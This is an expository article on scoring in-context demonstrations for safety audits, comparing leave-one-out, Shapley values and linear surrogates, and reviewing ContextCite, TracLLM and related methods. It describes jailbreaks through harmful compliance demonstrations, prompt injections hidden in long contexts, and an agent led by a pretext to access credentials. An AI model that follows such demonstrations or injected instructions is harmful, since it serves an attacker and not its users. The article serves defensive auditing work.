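# Additive attribution of in-context examples in safety audits

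## How the examples in a prompt are scored, and what an auditor asks

In in-context learning, a language model learns a task, or a manner of responding, from examples in its prompt. The model's parameters do not change, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. Each example, or demonstration, consists of a request and a response, and the real request follows the last example. For instance, a model given a few film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" will usually label the next review with one of those two words.

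Demonstrations can also shift behaviour that developers trained into a model, such as refusing harmful requests. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful compliance demonstrations, in which the assistant answers a harmful request, with benign ones, in which it answers a harmless request. They found that the mix affects how often models comply with a new harmful request.

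Auditors usually examine such a prompt after something has gone wrong. A model may have answered a request it should have refused, and the auditor wants to trace the jailbreak to particular demonstrations. Or an assistant may have started to behave oddly although nobody changed the model, so the prompt is the obvious place to look. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a Reddit joke had ended up in the model's context.

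Recent work applies the same kind of tracing to agents, whose prompts also hold memory entries and tool outputs. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark, links unsafe actions and refusals to the parts of the record that led to them. In one case, a series of exchanges builds a pretext, and a later instruction leads the agent to access credentials. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) cautions that attributions describe evidence in the visible history but do not establish the mechanism inside the model, and that they should support human judgment rather than replace it. The same limits apply to attributions for demonstrations.

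Auditors commonly use additive attribution, which gives each demonstration one score and treats the effect of any group as the sum of its members' scores. Some researchers find these sums accurate enough to work with. Others object that a behaviour may depend on combinations of demonstrations, which individual scores cannot express. Still others add scores for pairs and larger groups, called interaction indices.

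### The value function

All of these scores are computed from the same value function, $v$. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ demonstrations in the prompt. For any subset $S$ of $N$, the auditor deletes every demonstration outside $S$, leaves the others in their original order, sends the real request and measures the behaviour. The result is $v(S)$. So $v(N)$ is the behaviour under the full prompt, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the behaviour with no demonstrations.

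*Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings many explanation methods into one framework and describes each by three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the resulting function. Auditors need a summary because a prompt with twenty demonstrations has $2^{20}$ subsets, just over a million, and that is too many compliance rates to read individually.

Removing an example from a prompt is easier than removing an input in most of machine learning. Many models need a fixed set of inputs, so researchers have to blur, zero out or resample whatever they want to remove. A language model accepts prompts of varying length, so the auditor can delete the example's text.

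Wang and colleagues define $v(S)$ as the probability that the model generates one particular output, word for word. This works for tracing a known response, but it is less suited to auditing compliance, because a model can comply in many different wordings, and the probability of one transcript may drop while the model still complies. The natural $v(S)$ for a compliance audit is the compliance rate, meaning the share of responses that are not refusals.

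The notation also leaves out the order of the examples. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, ran four-example prompts in all 24 possible orders and found that examples tended to have more influence the later they appeared. A value function therefore applies to one prompt with its examples in one order, and reordering them may change every score.

### Three scores

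The leave-one-out score of demonstration $i$ is the change in behaviour when the auditor removes it from the full prompt:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

It needs only $n + 1$ measured values of $v$, and it describes the demonstration in the presence of all the others.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages over other circumstances as well. Imagine putting the demonstrations in one at a time and noting how much $v$ changes when $i$ goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders of insertion:

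$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The orderings apply only to the calculation, and the demonstrations keep their places in the prompt. The exact score requires a value for each of the $2^n$ subsets, so in practice people sample some orderings and average over them.

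A linear surrogate is a small model that stands in for the large one. The auditor thins the prompt at random many times, records $v(S)$ each time, and fits

$$\hat{v}(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

so that the predictions come close to the measurements, typically by least squares with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The weight $w_i$ then serves as the score of demonstration $i$. The best-known version for prompts, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, fits the log-odds of a response instead of its probability.

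"Additive" means something different for each method. A linear surrogate is additive by construction, since its prediction for any group is a sum of weights, but how well those predictions fit is an open question. Shapley values always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the total effect of the demonstrations, but the values for a smaller group need not sum to that group's effect. Leave-one-out scores have no guarantee of additivity, so anyone who adds them up is assuming it.

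If the value function is a sum, so that each demonstration contributes the same amount whatever else is in the prompt, the three scores agree, apart from sampling error and the effect of the surrogate's penalty. They differ when demonstrations interact.

### A worked example with two demonstrations

Suppose a prompt can include two demonstrations, A and B. The model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time with neither, 10% with either one alone, and 60% with both.

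Removing A from the full prompt lowers compliance from 0.60 to 0.10, so its leave-one-out score is 0.50. B gets the same score. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the demonstrations can be added. A adds 0.08 if it goes in first and 0.50 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is 0.29, as is B's. A linear surrogate fitted to all four subsets without a penalty also has weights of 0.29. The two methods always agree when there are two demonstrations, but can differ when there are three or more. The surrogate's intercept is −0.085, so it predicts a negative compliance rate for the empty prompt and 0.495 for the full one.

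The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out:

$$0.60 - 0.10 - 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.42$$

The two demonstrations together raise compliance by 0.58. Their separate effects add up to 0.16, which is 0.42 less than that, while their leave-one-out scores add up to 1.00, which is 0.42 more. An increase of 1.00 is also impossible from a starting rate of 0.02. Each leave-one-out score is correct, since removing either A or B alone lowers compliance by 0.50, but it is a mistake to treat the two scores as shares of one total.

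The Shapley values add up to 0.58, but many different prompts would produce the same values. The table compares three imaginary prompts, all with compliance of 0.02 with no demonstrations and 0.60 with both. The behaviour counts as stopped once compliance falls below 0.20.

| How A and B combine | Compliance with either one alone | Added by either one alone | Leave-one-out score, each | Shapley value, each | Interaction | Smallest stopping set |
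|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly jointly (the worked example) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Either one |
| As a plain sum | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | Both |
| As substitutes | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.58 | Both |

Wang and colleagues give everyday examples of the two extremes. A model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", though neither sentence is much use without the other. If two passages both give the release date of a television series, removing one hardly changes the model's answer, so leave-one-out scores both near zero.

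The apparent size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In the worked example, the interaction makes up 72 per cent of the joint effect on compliance. When the same behaviour is measured in log-odds, either demonstration alone adds 1.69 and the pair adds 4.30, so the interaction makes up about 21 per cent.

### Four questions an auditor may be asking

"Which demonstrations are responsible?" can mean at least four things:

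- **Would removing this demonstration stop the behaviour?** The leave-one-out score settles this by definition. Subtract it from $v(N)$, and the remainder is the compliance rate without the demonstration: 0.10 in the worked example, so yes.
- **Would this demonstration cause the behaviour alone?** The number to look at is $v(\{i\})$, which takes one run with that demonstration and nothing else. It is 0.10 in the worked example, so no. None of the three scores above supplies this number.
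- **What is the smallest stopping set?** This is the smallest set of demonstrations whose removal ends the behaviour. No single-demonstration score gives it.
- **How much did this group contribute?** If "contribute" means the loss on removal, the answer for a group $T$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus T)$. The sum of the Shapley values is certain to match it only when $T$ is the whole prompt.

The answers about necessity and sufficiency can differ sharply for the same demonstration. In the worked example, A is necessary for the behaviour but far from sufficient. If A and B are substitutes, A is sufficient but not necessary. If an auditor reports only that A scored 0.29, readers can't tell which of these is the case.

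Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, illustrate the point about stopping sets with a loan application. Suppose income and loan amount have the largest weights in a refusal of credit. The applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough to reverse the decision, whether both have to change, or whether even changing both would fail. They propose explaining the decision with an irreducible set of inputs, meaning that changing the whole set alters the decision but changing only part of it does not. Every smallest stopping set is irreducible, but not every irreducible set is the smallest. If removing A stops the behaviour, and so does removing B and C together but not either one alone, then B and C form an irreducible set that is not the smallest.

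The table shows why Shapley values cannot identify the smallest stopping set. All three prompts have the same values, but removing one demonstration is enough in one prompt, while the others require removing both. Leave-one-out scores fail in a prompt with three demonstrations. If any two are enough to keep compliance at 0.60, every leave-one-out score is zero and the auditor has to remove two. If any one is enough, every score is still zero, but the auditor has to remove all three. Scores for demonstrations on their own fail in the same way. If none of the three has an effect alone, the behaviour may need any two of them, in which case the auditor has to remove two, or it may need all three, in which case removing one is enough.

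People do use the scores of individual examples as a shortcut in the search. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a method for the equivalent problem in training data. It estimates each training point's influence on a prediction, adds up the influences, and looks for the smallest set whose total would flip the prediction. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies the related problem of finding the set whose removal changes the outcome most. It reports that picking points by fixed scores can fail because the individual estimates contain errors and because the influence of a set is not the sum of its points' influences. An auditor of a prompt can use this kind of shortcut to find a candidate set, then test it with one more run.

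Group contributions are easy to get wrong in a similar way. In the earlier example, any one of the three demonstrations is enough. Each has a Shapley value of 0.58 / 3, or about 0.19, so A and B together appear to account for 0.39. But removing A and B changes nothing, because C is still there, and adding them to an empty prompt raises compliance by the full 0.58. The 0.39 is an average over different combinations of demonstrations, and it matches neither measurement. If the auditor already has a particular group in mind, it is simpler to delete that group and measure the change in compliance.

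### Where the scores come from

Researchers first scored demonstrations in order to pick good ones, because the accuracy of few-example prompts varied a great deal from one random choice of examples to the next. They used methods for valuing training data. These methods had required a lot of compute, since measuring the effect of a training set means training a model on it. With in-context learning, the examples in the prompt act as the training set, and testing a different set takes one more pass through the model.

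Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, ran tens of thousands of prompts, each with three or four examples from a pool of about a thousand. They scored each example in two ways. CondAcc is the average accuracy of the prompts that contain the example. The other score comes from datamodels, which are linear surrogates with a separate weight for each example in each position. Drawing prompts from the 20 best-scoring examples raised average accuracy by 7.7 percentage points with CondAcc and 6.3 with datamodels. On unseen combinations of examples, the datamodels' predictions correlated with the model's output at between 0.84 and 0.96.

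Nguyen and Wong independently took a similar approach, with pools of 400 examples and up to 52 in a prompt. Their influence score for an example is the mean accuracy of prompts that include it minus the mean accuracy of prompts that don't. This score is closely related to the Shapley value. Chang and Jia show that if only prompts of exactly $K$ examples count, the Shapley value of an example in a pool of $M$ reduces to the same difference. For such prompts, the difference equals $M/(M-K)$ times the example's CondAcc score minus the overall average accuracy, $M/(M-K) \times (\text{CondAcc} - \text{average accuracy})$, so all three scores rank examples identically.

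A selection score for an example in a pool is averaged over random companion examples and many test questions. An auditor has one prompt with fixed companions, and often a single request. Selection is also easier because the scores only have to put the better examples near the top, so an error in a score's size does no harm if it doesn't change the ranking.

Two methods from 2024 came closer to scoring the examples in a given prompt, but still aimed at accuracy. *DETAIL* (2024) treats the model as if it were internally fitting a regression to the demonstrations, and uses the model's hidden states to calculate each one's influence on that regression. This needs access to the model's internals but very few passes through the model. The paper uses the scores to reorder demonstrations, drop unhelpful ones and find wrong labels. In a test with 4 wrong labels among 20 demonstrations, leave-one-out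 found the wrong labels about as poorly as random guessing.

In *DemoShapley*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) started from a prompt with no demonstrations and added randomly chosen ones in random order. They scored each demonstration by the average change in accuracy after it was added. Unlike the fixed-size scores, these cover prompts of every length up to a limit. They used the scores to choose demonstrations, detect wrong labels and reduce gender bias in income predictions. One task was recognising toxic text, but they still measured accuracy there, not whether the model would comply with a harmful request. High-scoring demonstrations generally helped, but adding too many sometimes lowered accuracy, even when all had positive scores.

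## The view that additive scores are good enough

The case for additive scores is practical. An auditor wants to find the parts of a prompt that matter, and can check any set of scores by deleting text and running the model again. If the scores predict how the deletions change the output, it matters little that the model is not exactly additive.

Most of the evidence comes from work on context attribution, which traces a response to the parts of the prompt that led the model to produce it. These parts, called sources, can be sentences, passages or whole documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat scoring in-context examples as a special case of context attribution, although their tests use news articles and encyclopedia pages.

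### How ContextCite works

Their method, ContextCite, starts from a response that the model has already given. The user splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and chooses the part of the response to trace. ContextCite then fits a linear surrogate in four steps:

1. Thin the context at random. Each source stays with probability one half, independently of the others.
2. Compute the probability that the model would produce the original words from the thinned context. The model doesn't have to write anything new, so this takes one pass.
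3. Convert that probability to log-odds. A weighted sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so log-odds suit a linear fit better.
4. After enough thinned contexts, fit the surrogate to the log-odds, with the usual penalty on small weights, and use its weights as the scores.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer. Contexts with some sentences removed fell into four clusters, depending on whether they kept both of these sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a weighted sum described the model's behaviour well.

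That surrogate needed only 32 thinned contexts, fewer than the number of sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many measurements as sources, but if only $k$ of $d$ sources matter, sparse regression on random halves of the context needs a number that grows as $k \log d$. Long contexts therefore need only slightly more measurements than short ones, as long as $k$ stays small. To test whether $k$ stays small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sources one at a time and counted a source as relevant if its removal changed the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more. Few sources were relevant, even in long articles.

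### How well the scores predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. The tasks were answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require facts from several documents, and summarizing news stories. They fitted each surrogate to 32, 64, 128 or 256 thinned contexts.

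They used two measures. The first is the drop in the log-probability of the response after removing the top $k$ sources, for $k$ of 1, 3 and 5. A bigger drop means the method found more important sources. The second tests additivity more directly. For each of many new thinned contexts, they added up the scores of the remaining sources to predict the effect, then computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects across the contexts.

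Even with 32 thinned contexts, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both measures. The alternatives included leave-one-out scores, the similarity in meaning between source and response, and scores from the model's gradients or attention weights. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results. ContextCite also did better than Kernel SHAP, a regression that weights thinned contexts so that its coefficients estimate Shapley values. Removing ContextCite's top sources caused larger drops, especially when there were few thinned contexts to learn from.

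The rank correlation does not measure errors in the size of the predicted effects. An auditor can decide which source to inspect first from the ranking alone, but to find a stopping set, the auditor has to know whether compliance will fall below a particular level.

The result closest to a safety audit concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model will read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the injected text was the top-scored source more than 95% of the time. On Llama-3-8B, the injected text scored highest in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it scored highest in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 automatically optimised attacks, so the 95% figure depends heavily on the larger Llama-3-8B set.

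Some of the misses happened when an attack only partly worked, for instance when the injected text added one wrong detail to an otherwise normal answer. In another miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article, and the top score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise that article even without the injected text, so that sentence was probably the real cause of the refusal.

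### Getting the scores more cheaply

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation such scores require. In *AttriBoT* (2024), Liu, Kandpal and Raffel approximate leave-one-out scores more than 300 times faster than direct calculation. They reuse computations that the shortened prompts share, and substitute a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. They also delete whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.

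That last shortcut assumes that sentence scores add up to the effect of removing the paragraph. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 70-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The sum of the sentence scores correlated at 0.97 with the effect of removing the whole paragraph. This is the most direct evidence of near-additivity in this line of work, but the test never adds scores across paragraphs, even when an answer combines facts from two of them. The sums could also be consistently too large or too small and still correlate highly with the measured effects.

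Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, nearly eliminate the cost of scoring a new response. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which measure how strongly each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) feeds into the model's computation of the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some are much better guides to influence than others. AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head $h$ and computes

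$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h A_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to source $i$, averaged over the tokens of the response.

Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 thinned prompts each, or about 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring a new response took less than half the time of a single pass. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the scores were about as good as those from surrogates fitted separately to each example with many thinned prompts. The learned coefficients made a real difference on Phi-3.5-mini, where a simple average over all heads did badly. Coefficients learned from general instruction-following data worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

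AT2 still predicts the effect of a deletion by adding up scores, and it is trained to predict the log-odds for prompts with some examples removed. It reduces the compute needed for additive scores, but if a weighted sum fits a prompt badly, AT2 has no term for how the examples act in combination.

### Tracing attacks in long contexts

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for forensic work after an attack, when the investigator knows the output is wrong and needs to find the text responsible. They object to Shapley values on two grounds. First, Shapley values take a lot of computation, since every step of every sampled order requires a pass through a long prompt. Second, if a text matters only once another text is present, most of the orders provide little information, and averaging over them all hides the few large changes.

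TracLLM reduces computation by searching in groups. To find $K$ texts, it splits the context into about $2K$ groups, scores each group, keeps the best $K$, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one text. To reduce dilution, it averages only the largest 20% of a group's changes. It then takes the highest score from several scoring methods. Unlike Shapley values, the final scores don't sum to the total effect, and Wang and colleagues use them only to rank texts.

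In their main test, which used Llama-3.1-8B, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents that averaged more than 10,000 words. They split the documents into 100-word passages, and each method flagged five passages. The table shows the share of flagged passages that contained the instruction, on three sets of documents, and the time per response on the first set.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Seconds per response, MuSiQue |
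|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 thinned contexts | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 411 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 404 |

Shapley values worked well but took several times as much computation. At 40,000 words, TracLLM was about 18 times faster than Shapley with 20 orderings. Leave-one-out did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after any one deletion. Testing each passage alone took very little computation and was nearly perfect, since any one copy was enough to produce the output. But when Wang and colleagues split an attack into two texts that worked only together, this method found only 14% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

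The TracLLM paper also reports tests of whether removing the flagged texts stopped the attack. With three copies of the attack text inserted, removing the five top-scored passages cut the attack's success rate from 77–96% to 3% or less. With ten copies, the researchers ran TracLLM, removed the texts it found, and repeated the process until the output changed. This took about two rounds on average and cut the success rate from 79% to 1%. An auditor could use the same routine on demonstrations, and it doesn't require the scores to be additive.

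If the output needs every text in some set, or if any one text in the set is enough, TracLLM with Shapley scores provably includes the whole set among its top $K$, as long as $K$ is at least the size of the set. These two cases are idealised, and many prompts fit neither, such as one in which any three of ten demonstrations are enough.

### Leave-one-out scores at a cost independent of length

In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues at Google and Yale gave this approach a theoretical guarantee. Their paper, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, shows how to estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of model calls that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The guarantee holds if higher-order effects shrink quickly enough, a condition they call stability.

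To state the condition, they give each part $i$ of the prompt a deletion weight $w_i$. A weight of 0 keeps the part and a weight of 1 deletes it, while values in between partly mask it in the model's attention. The measured output, $\phi(w)$, is then a smooth function that they can expand around the full prompt:

$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} b_{ij} w_i w_j + \sum_{i,j,k} c_{ijk} w_i w_j w_k + \dots$$

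Here $a_i$ is the effect of starting to fade out part $i$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, $b_{ij}$ describes how fading one part changes the effect of fading the other. Let $\|T^{(r)}\|$ be the overall size of the coefficients of order $r$, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The output is stable if

$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every order $r \ge 1$ and every $B > 0$, where $\alpha(B)$ doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The proof uses $B = 4$. The pair coefficients together can then be no larger than $\alpha(4)/16$ and the triple coefficients no larger than $\alpha(4)/64$, with the limit falling by a factor of four at each further order.

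Under this condition, the number of calls needed for an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, so halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method limited to the same kind of calls can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Each call fades all the parts at once in a random direction and calculates how the gradient changes along that direction. Averaging over many directions separates each part's effect from the effects of the others. The algorithm then deletes the few parts whose estimates look noisiest. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary pass and requires the model's gradients, so an auditor who can only send prompts can't use this method.

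Liaw and colleagues checked the idea on Llama-3.2-1B, with a prompt of 12 short passages and a question that only the seventh could answer. They scored that passage by deleting it, then put it back and applied the method to the other eleven. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability predicts. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and intended them as a proof of concept. The eleven passages were also irrelevant to the question, so weak interactions were to be expected.

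The savings matter most when a prompt has thousands of parts. With a hundred demonstrations, exact leave-one-out scores need only 101 values of $v$. At an error of $\alpha(4)/16$, the settings used in the proof include about 360 outright deletions, more than the number of demonstrations, so the algorithm would delete each demonstration in turn.

### Whether the premises carry over to demonstrations

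The case for additive scores depends on two premises, that few sources matter and that they combine nearly linearly on the log-odds scale. Both have decent support when the sources are sentences in a document. The evidence is weaker for individual words, for which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower rank correlations. They suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. They also expect linearity to fail when many sources contain the same information.

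Demonstrations may resemble that last case. An injected instruction is a single strong cause, and even five copies of it add up to only a few causes. A prompt with a hundred similar demonstrations of harmful compliance may have a hundred weak causes that can largely replace one another. None of the five methods above has been tested on such a prompt, so what follows is reasoning about how they would behave.

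Suppose each demonstration adds 0.04 to the log-odds of compliance, and the effects add up perfectly. Together, a hundred demonstrations add 4, enough to raise compliance from about 12% to 88%. But removing one changes the odds by only 4%, far below the factor of two that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to define a relevant source. If the penalty in the regression sets weights below 0.05 to zero, every demonstration gets a score of zero. A fit without the penalty could recover the weights, but it would need many more prompts with some demonstrations removed. It would also give every demonstration the same score, so the auditor would learn that the number of demonstrations matters but not which ones to remove.

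If the demonstrations are substitutes, any one of them is enough to produce the behavior. The surrogate can then learn their effect only from thinned prompts that omit them all. With five substitutes, one in 32 randomly halved prompts omits them all, so 500 thinned prompts include about 16 such cases. This may be why ContextCite worked fairly well with five copies of an instruction. With 20 substitutes, the chance that a thinned prompt omits them all is about one in a million.

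Random halving also gives little information about prompts that are nearly full or nearly empty. With a hundred demonstrations, about 96% of halvings keep between 40 and 60 of them. Compliance could rise steeply over the first ten demonstrations, then level off, and still look like a straight line between 40 and 60. The surrogate would then predict compliance well for new halvings but get it wrong for a prompt with five demonstrations.

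Switching to log-odds also makes the scores harder to estimate in an audit. ContextCite computes the exact probability of a known response from the model, whereas an auditor usually estimates a compliance rate from a limited number of sampled responses. If the auditor samples 20 responses and all or none of them comply, the estimated log-odds are infinite. The auditor then needs more samples or a correction, and the choice of correction affects the scores.

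Supporters of additive scores can reasonably reply that Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to set aside a few thinned contexts and check the surrogate's predictions on them before trusting the scores. That check would expose the surrogate whose weights are all zero. It would miss the curve that levels off if the test prompts also kept a random half of the demonstrations, but an auditor can add tests with very few demonstrations or nearly all of them. A later section covers how linear surrogates compare on unseen prompts with methods that score combinations, and the evidence that models add up signals from examples internally.

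### Accurate leave-one-out scores can still mislead

Stability does not show that interactions are small enough to ignore. Setting one deletion weight to 1 and the rest to 0 in the expansion gives a leave-one-out effect of $a_i + b_{ii} + c_{iii} + \dots$, in which no coefficient involves two different parts. Interactions between parts add noise that the algorithm has to average away, so its success shows only that it can estimate leave-one-out scores despite those interactions.

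An extreme case makes the difference clear. Take a hundred demonstrations, any one of which is enough to produce the behaviour, and let

$$\phi(w) = 1 - w_1 w_2 \cdots w_{100}$$

This function equals 1 while any demonstration remains whole and 0 when all are gone. The only coefficients beyond the constant are of order 100, and their overall size is $1/\sqrt{100!}$, or about $10^{-79}$. The function therefore satisfies the bound at $B = 4$ with $\alpha(4)$ below $10^{-18}$. Every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero, and the algorithm would estimate it almost perfectly, even though removing the whole group ends the behaviour.

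The same bound weakens as groups grow. When an auditor removes $k$ parts together, the possible effect of order $r$ grows by a factor of $k^{r/2}$. With 16 parts that factor is $4^r$, which cancels the decay. A guarantee about single deletions therefore doesn't extend to a large group, and a stopping set may well be large when a prompt has many similar demonstrations.

The five copies of the malicious instruction were a milder case of this problem. Wang and colleagues calculated those leave-one-out scores exactly, so a better estimate would not have changed which passages were flagged. About four in five of the flagged passages were still the wrong ones.

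## The view that additive scores cannot answer the auditor's questions

Critics of additive scores mainly argue that even an auditor with exact scores would not know whether deleting a demonstration stops the behaviour, whether that demonstration would cause it alone, or which set of demonstrations to delete. The best-known argument for this is a theorem about machine-learning models in general. The theorem does not apply to prompts as it stands, but a simpler counting argument does.

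### Scores that do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies scores for the input features of a trained model, such as income in a loan model. People use these scores to predict what the model would do if an input changed. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan may want to know whether raising or lowering some feature would help, and a hospital may want to know whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark on the image.

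The theorem covers every scoring method with two properties. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input under study and $\mu$ a baseline, meaning a distribution of other inputs, often the training data. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

A method is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values, as defined in SHAP, the standard software for them, are both complete and linear. So is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. For a prompt, $v(\varnothing)$ replaces the baseline average, and Shapley values still have both properties. Leave-one-out scores and surrogate weights are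 linear in this sense but not complete.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of scores as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises with a certain feature near $x$, and the alternative is that it falls. The user looks only at the scores and decides, perhaps with the help of a coin, whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. The theorem is that no test based on complete and linear scores can beat this:

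$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over an interval around $x$ and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that follow any chosen pattern near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

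A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Let the input under study be 0 and the baseline be the single point 1. Completeness then forces the score to be $f(0) - f(1)$, whatever the model does in between. Suppose two models both output 0 at 0 and −1 at 1, so that both have a score of 1. The first model's output rises until the input reaches 0.2 and then falls, while the second's falls all the way. A small increase in the input from 0 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, but the score is the same for both.

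The general proof does this for any feature. It fixes the model's behaviour near $x$, then adjusts a slope outside that neighbourhood until the score takes any chosen value. A model that rises near $x$ and one that falls there can therefore have the same score, so a test based only on scores cannot distinguish them.

Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered the small family of models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ more than a quarter of the time.

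They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and scored 20 test examples per network. Five datasets were tables (on wines, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three were sets of small images. To find the true answer for a feature, they varied it in steps by up to 10% in either direction and recorded the output. They then tested whether the scores predicted if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the tables, methods based only on the network's behavior near the input sometimes did much better, including the plain gradient and LIME, a linear surrogate fitted to slightly altered inputs. On the images, every method was about as good as guessing.

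These experiments test small changes to an input. Deleting a demonstration is a different kind of change because it moves the demonstration all the way to its baseline, and the Shapley value averages the effects of such deletions. The poor results on these datasets are therefore weak evidence about prompts.

### Why prompts need a different argument

As stated, the theorem does not apply to demonstrations, because they don't vary over an interval. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that the proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values, but a demonstration has only two values, in the prompt or out of it. If the auditor asks what happens when a demonstration is removed, the question already involves both values, so there is no third value at which to adjust the function.

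A second mismatch is that the models constructed in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, so their features do not interact, and the scores mislead because each function is nonlinear. In a prompt, each demonstration is either present or absent, and a function of a single two-valued input is always linear. If the value function is a sum of such functions, each Shapley value equals the effect of deleting that demonstration. So if additive scores fail on prompts, the cause has to be interactions.

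The direct counterpart for prompts is a matter of counting. A value function for $n$ demonstrations has $2^n$ values. With $v(\varnothing)$ fixed, $2^n - 1$ are free. Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of them, so a full set of scores amounts to $n$ linear equations, which leaves a family of value functions with

$$2^n - 1 - n$$

dimensions that all share the same scores. For ten demonstrations that is 1,023 − 10 = 1,013 dimensions. Compliance rates have to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far the family extends but does not reduce its dimension, provided at least one member has every rate strictly inside those limits. Leave-one-out scores and unpenalised surrogate weights also supply $n$ equations each, so the same count applies to them.

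For two demonstrations the family has one dimension, and the three imaginary prompts in the opening section are three points along it.

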